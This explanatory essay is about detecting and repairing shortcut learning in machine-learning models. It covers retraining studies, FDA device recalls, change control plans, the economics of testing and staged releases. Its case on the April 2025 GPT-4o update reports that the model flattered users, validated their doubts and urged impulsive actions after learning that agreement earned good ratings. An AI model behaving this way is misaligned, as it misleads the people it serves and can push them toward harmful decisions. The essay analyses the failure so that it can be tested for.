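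The researchers trained six open models on data with a link of this strength, then tested them with the link reversed. On the maths task, the average AUC was 0.062, far worse than guessing, because the models nearly always followed the misleading opinion. The correction raised it to 0.725. In another task, the models had to tell lawyers from paralegals by their biographies, with gender as the shortcut. There, the correction raised the average AUC from 0.271 to 0.930. Models trained on balanced data reached 0.688 on the maths task and 0.938 on the biographies.

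The reversed link is an extreme test. For models without this special training, AUC rose from 0.113 to 0.609 on the maths task but only from 0.762 to 0.792 on the biographies. The method also requires the user to know the shortcut and all its values. Each use costs more, because the maths task takes three queries instead of one and the biographies needed a second language model for editing. Over ten million requests, those extra queries could cost more than retraining the model once.

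### What a quick patch can miss or break

A model's worst-group score can improve while the model still relies on the shortcut. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied last-layer retraining to a skin-cancer classifier. Nearly half the harmless lesions in the classifier's data had a coloured patch on the skin beside them, and none of the cancers did. To test the model on cancers with patches, the researchers pasted patches into some of the cancer images.

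| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Cancer, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |
| Harmless, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Harmless, patch | 100% | 95.8% |

The repaired model found many more cancers, but it would also wrongly flag about 223 of every 1,000 harmless lesions without a patch, up from 57 before the repair. A developer who retested the model only on cancers would have missed this increase in false alarms.

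Le and colleagues also looked at which parts of the image activated individual features. Some features responded to the lesion and others to the patch, and retraining removed many of the patch features. A third group responded to the lesion when it was alone but to the patch when there was one, and retraining kept some of these. The researchers acknowledge that such activation maps can mislead, but the accuracy figures also suggest that the patch probably still affected the model's answers. After retraining, the model recognised 98.6% of cancers with a patch and 85.8% of those without. One possible reason is that the model learned to recognise the pasting, since the retraining set also contained pasted patches, and only on cancers.

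Checking a repair is hardest when examples without the shortcut are rare. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five corrections, mostly on sets of 1,000 images. The smallest groups had eight images for training and two for validation, which developers use to choose between versions of a model. Before any correction, one tumour classifier scored 99.0% on the validation images and 55.3% on a test with groups of equal size.

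The researchers therefore chose corrections by their average accuracy across the four groups instead. With two images in a group, a single image changes that average by 12.5 points. A correction that works on 60% of such images has a 36% chance of getting both right and scoring 100% on that group. Some corrections did better on the final test when given less accurate group labels. The researchers attribute this mainly to the tiny validation groups.

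Last-layer retraining brought mostly modest gains in this study. With eight retraining images per group, it raised the tumour classifier's average over the four groups from 55.3% to 63.2%. The test was harsh because the researchers retrained the network on images it had already seen and often memorised, while Kirichenko and colleagues had used images it had not seen. On pictures of ovarian follicles, with 93 retraining images per group, the average rose from 72.5% to 82.7%.

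The most consistent method took more work. It edits each image until the model changes its answer, has an expert check whether the edit changed anything relevant, and trains the model on the edits that did not. With four edits per image, an expert would have to judge about 4,000 pictures for a set of 1,000. Delzer and Bender used an unbiased model instead of an expert. The method had the highest average in six of nine comparisons, but on one version of the tumour data it left the average unchanged at 75.4% and lowered the worst group's score from 42.1% to 36.2%.

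A patched model should be retested on much more than the failure that prompted the patch. A fix to well-designed ordinary software may affect only one part of the program, but a model uses the same weights for many kinds of input, so changing them to fix errors on one group can alter its answers for every other group. Underspecification adds to the risk, because versions of a model that score equally well on a standard test can still behave differently in deployment. The model may also rely on a second shortcut that the patch doesn't address. While looking for the shortcuts they had planned to study, Delzer and Bender came across another possible one, a black bar that appeared only on images of healthy tissue.

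After a repair, a developer should rerun the held-out test, all the earlier stress tests and the comparison of groups, and check the original failure on new examples. If the tests run automatically, this takes about the same amount of work before and after release. But a repair after release also creates work outside the model. For example, a hospital that tuned its alert threshold to the old model's scores may have to tune it again.

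### Three failures found in use

Harm costs vary far more than retraining times. The table compares three AI systems whose failures came to light after release.

| | Health-risk algorithm | GPT-4o update | Waymo's driving software |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people found the failure | Researchers compared scores with illness | Users complained | Crash reports and Waymo's own reviews |
| Time in use | Years | About four days | Two years from the first cited collision to the full update |
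| Repair | Predict health as well as cost | Return to an earlier version | Software update |
| Known harm | Sick Black patients missed out on extra care | Flattery and encouragement of rash acts | 16 collisions, no injuries |
| Type of failure | Shortcut and bias | Probably a shortcut | Brittleness |

American hospitals used the health-risk algorithm to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm measured illness by the cost of care. Hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so it underestimated Black patients' needs. Obermeyer and colleagues reported in 2019 that Black patients made up 17.7% of those the algorithm automatically selected for extra help. Correcting the disparity would have raised their share to 46.5%.

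The algorithm predicted costs well, so a held-out test on costs could not reveal the problem. But if the algorithm should predict how much care a patient needs, relying on past spending is a shortcut, because the link between spending and need differs between the groups. The repair was fairly simple. The researchers worked with the manufacturer to train a version that predicted a mix of health and cost, which reduced their measure of the bias by 84%. Hospitals could have compared scores with illness in the same way years earlier, using records they already had.

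The GPT-4o failure lasted only days but exposed a very large number of people, because ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*). The update, released on 25 April 2025, validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April. By the next day, the company had finished the rollback for free users and expected to finish it for paying users within hours (The Decoder, *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone*, 2025).

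The Decoder also reports that OpenAI had given too much weight in training to users' immediate "thumbs up" ratings. If OpenAI's account is right, and the model came to agree with users because agreement earned good ratings, it had learned a shortcut. OpenAI withdrew the update quickly because it still had the previous version, but this did not correct the training, which OpenAI said it would also change.

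*The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes how OpenAI's evaluations before release missed the problem. The company had asked testers to judge tone and style but gave them no explicit instructions about flattery. Some testers felt the model was slightly off. A contrastive test like the maths task, which changes only the user's opinion, would have checked directly for one form of the problem.

The Waymo case is the best documented, thanks to a filing with NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2025) lists seven collisions with chains or gates between December 2022 and April 2024, and nine more with such barriers between February and December 2024. Waymo had already identified the problem and was working on updates when NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024. The company released the main update on 7 November and had installed it on every car by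 26 December.

The filing gives no root cause beyond how the software detected or responded to the barriers. A chain across a driveway is a mildly unusual obstacle, so the collisions fit the definition of brittleness, but the filing contains no evidence of a spurious correlation. Once someone had thought of the problem, Waymo could have tested for it in a simulator or on a track.

The case also shows why a recall is a poor measure of repair cost. Waymo decided on the recall in May 2025, four months after it had updated all 1,212 cars. It owned them all, so no customer had to visit a garage. Waymo still had the cost of dealing with the regulator. NHTSA closed its investigation in July 2025, fourteen months after opening it, according to The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025).

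The harm from such a flaw also grows with the size of the fleet. NHTSA later investigated a driverless Waymo car that drove around a stopped school bus while children were getting off. By then, according to the agency, Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. At that rate, a flaw that causes one collision per million miles would cause about a hundred a year. Waymo's software had already driven more than 100 million miles, and the agency thought it likely that similar school bus incidents had happened before, so even a dangerous and visible failure can go unreported for some time.

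### Do untested medical devices have more recalls?

Three cases are too few to show whether earlier testing generally prevents failures, but medical devices offer a larger sample. Most AI medical devices in the United States reach the market through a route called 510(k), which does not require makers to test them on new patients first.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to its recall records. Sixty of the devices were recalled, for a total of 182 recalls. After adjustment for company type, clearance year and medical specialty, the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation as for those with it (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

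Of the 182 recalls, 43.4% came within a year of clearance, which the researchers describe as about double the rate for all 510(k) devices. Diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause, accounting for 109 recalls. When the study ended, 108 recalls were still open, and 20 of those had been open for more than three years.

A newer study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), found weaker evidence. Among the 903 devices it followed, makers recalled 7.8% of those without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. But much of that gap may come from differences between the devices. Makers recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with hardware, compared with 2.1% of software-only products, and a scanner can be recalled for reasons unrelated to AI.

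Ren and colleagues adjusted for this difference, but Lee and colleagues did not list it among their adjustments. For a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems, the estimated chance of a recall within a year was 3.7% with a clinical study and 4.9% without. The 95% ranges, 1.2% to 12.7% and 1.6% to 16.8%, overlap almost completely. Devices whose records lacked information about clinical studies had 1.39 times the recall rate of devices with a study, with a range of 0.84 to 3.52. The researchers count this as an increased risk because they required only an 80% probability that the true ratio was above 1.

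Devices without clinical validation had more recalls in both studies, but how much of the difference better testing would have removed is unclear, because companies that run clinical studies may also be more careful in other ways. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of failure, since Lee and colleagues could not count software fixes that companies made without calling them recalls. Neither study reports how many of the failures involved shortcuts.

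### Changes approved in advance

Getting permission to install a fix in a medical device can take longer than making the fix. In the United States, a company normally needs a new clearance before it makes a change that could significantly affect a cleared device's safety or effectiveness. Since Congress changed the law in December 2022, companies can ask the FDA to approve certain future changes in advance, as part of a *predetermined change control plan*.

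Under FDA guidance finalised in December 2024, such a plan describes the changes the company expects to make, explains how it will develop, test and install them, and assesses their risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

Suppose the maker of an X-ray model expects hospitals to buy new scanners. Its plan might allow it to retrain the model on images from each new scanner, provided that the AUC stays above 0.90 overall and above 0.87 for women, men and each age group. If the model later fails on a new scanner, the company already has permission to retrain it and can release the retrained model as soon as it passes these tests. This shortens the time during which the failure harms patients.

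The saving applies only to changes that the company foresaw. If the repair requires a new kind of input that isn't in the plan, the company may need a new clearance. The plan also doesn't help detect failures. In the X-ray example, somebody would still have to notice that the model was doing badly on the new scanner.

### When a test pays

Whether a test is worth running before release depends on four quantities: the chance *p* that the model has a certain flaw, the chance *d* that the test catches it, the cost *E* of repairing it before release, and the expected cost *L* if the test misses it. *L* includes the later repair and the harm the flaw causes.

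Without the test, the expected cost of the flaw is *pL*. With the test, the developer pays *E* if the test catches the flaw and *L* if it doesn't, so the expected cost is *p*[*dE* + (1 − *d*)*L*]. The difference between the two is the value of the test, which pays for itself when

*p* × *d* × (*L* − *E*) > cost of the test + cost of its false alarms

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of containing a flaw (*p* = 0.2), a test has a 60% chance of finding it (*d* = 0.6), and fixing it early costs $100,000 (*E*). If missing the flaw would cost $2 million, the test is worth 0.2 × 0.6 × $1,900,000 = $228,000. If missing it would cost $150,000, the test is worth 0.2 × 0.6 × $50,000 = $6,000.

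False alarms can offset much of what early testing saves. Suppose 80% of models are sound, the test wrongly flags one sound model in ten, and each investigation costs $25,000. False alarms then cost an average of 0.8 × 0.1 × $25,000 = $2,000 per model tested. If the test would otherwise save $6,000 per model, it pays only if it costs less than $4,000 to run.

The two values of *L* could describe the same flaw. If a failure would cost the developer $150,000 and its users another $1.85 million, the test is worth $228,000 to the developer and users combined but only $6,000 to the developer. The health-risk algorithm is an example, since most of the harm fell on patients who had no part in choosing it. Fines, lawsuits and lost customers shift some of the loss back to the developer, which gives it more reason to test.

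The rule also assumes that an early repair works. If repairs succeed only 70% of the time and the developer releases the model anyway, a caught flaw costs *E* + 0.3*L* on average, and the value of the test becomes *p* × *d* × (0.7*L* − *E*). That is $156,000 in the expensive case and $600 in the cheap one. Failed repairs are a realistic concern, given how much of the flaw remained in Le and colleagues' classifier after last-layer retraining. A developer can avoid the extra cost by withholding a model it cannot repair, but then loses the income or benefit the model would have brought.

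Each further test adds less value. In the $2 million case, a second test that also catches 60% of flaws, independently of the first, is worth 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.6 × $1,900,000 = $91,200. If the second test resembles the first, it will miss many of the same flaws and be worth much less. For a flaw that no test covers, *d* is close to zero however many tests the developer runs.

In practice, *p* and *d* are guesses. Published results, such as Yu and colleagues' review of radiology algorithms, can give a starting point for *p*. *d* is harder to estimate, though a developer can plant known flaws in copies of a model and count how many the test finds. Planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones, so the count may overstate *d*. The developer doesn't need an exact value if the test is worthwhile even with a pessimistic estimate of *d*.

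### Releasing in stages

A developer that can't settle the question with tests can release the model to a small share of users first and widen the release if nothing goes wrong. The developer then accepts some harm in exchange for evidence from real use.

Suppose a flaw causes 1,000 failures a day when all users have the new model. The developer notices after 50 failures and then needs three days to withdraw the model. After a full release, there are 50 failures in just over an hour and another 3,000 during the withdrawal, for a total of about 3,050. If only 1% of users have the model, there are ten failures a day, so the developer takes five days to notice, but the withdrawal adds only 30 failures, for a total of 80.

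Nearly all the saving comes from the three days after discovery, because in both cases 50 people suffer a failure before the developer notices. Staging therefore helps most when diagnosis and repair are slow. It is least suitable when a single failure is a disaster, such as a car hitting a child. The developer then has more reason to test in a simulator or on a closed track first.

A small release can also end before a rare failure occurs. By the 3/*n* rule, 10,000 independent uses without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of three in 10,000. If the first users are all volunteers who like new technology, their experience may also be a poor guide to how the model treats everyone else.

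In a staged release, the developer must also look for the right problem. Before fully launching its GPT-4o update, OpenAI ran A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of users. The favourable results helped persuade the company to launch, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. If users like flattery, their ratings will not reveal it. OpenAI has since promised more ways for users to test models and give feedback before release, but this will help only if the feedback covers more than whether they enjoyed the answer. A staged release would also have done little to reveal the health-risk algorithm's bias, because no single patient or doctor could see that it treated two groups differently.

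When a new version is safer than the old one, a slow rollout keeps the less safe version in use longer. Waymo took seven weeks to install its barrier update on the whole fleet, and the last of the 16 collisions happened on 11 December 2024, about two weeks before the rollout finished. It is unclear from the filing whether that car already had the new software.
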